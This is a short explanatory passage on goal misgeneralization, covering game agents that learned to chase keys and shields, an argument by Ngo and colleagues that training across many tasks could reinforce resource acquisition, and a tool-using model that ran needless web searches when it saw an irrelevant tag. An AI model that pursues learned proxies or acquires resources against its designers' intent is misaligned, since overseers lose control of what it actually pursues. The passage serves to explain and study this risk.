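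Broader training should remove many accidental cues, since a wall that accompanies the reward in one task will be absent from the next. But Ngo and colleagues expect some correlations to survive because they are not accidental. Acquiring resources helps with many real tasks, so training on a wide range of tasks could keep reinforcing this behavior. On this view, the keys and shields are better models of the danger than the end wall, because collecting them helped the agents earn reward.

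Language models also differ from the game agents in that they can read instructions and may know what their designers intended. Nobody could explain to the CoinRun agent that the coin mattered. Ngo and colleagues argue, however, that knowing what the designers want does not make a model pursue it, because training selects for reward and for whatever the network learns easily. Yang and colleagues trained a tool-using model that shows this on a small scale. An irrelevant tag often caused it to run web searches it didn't need.
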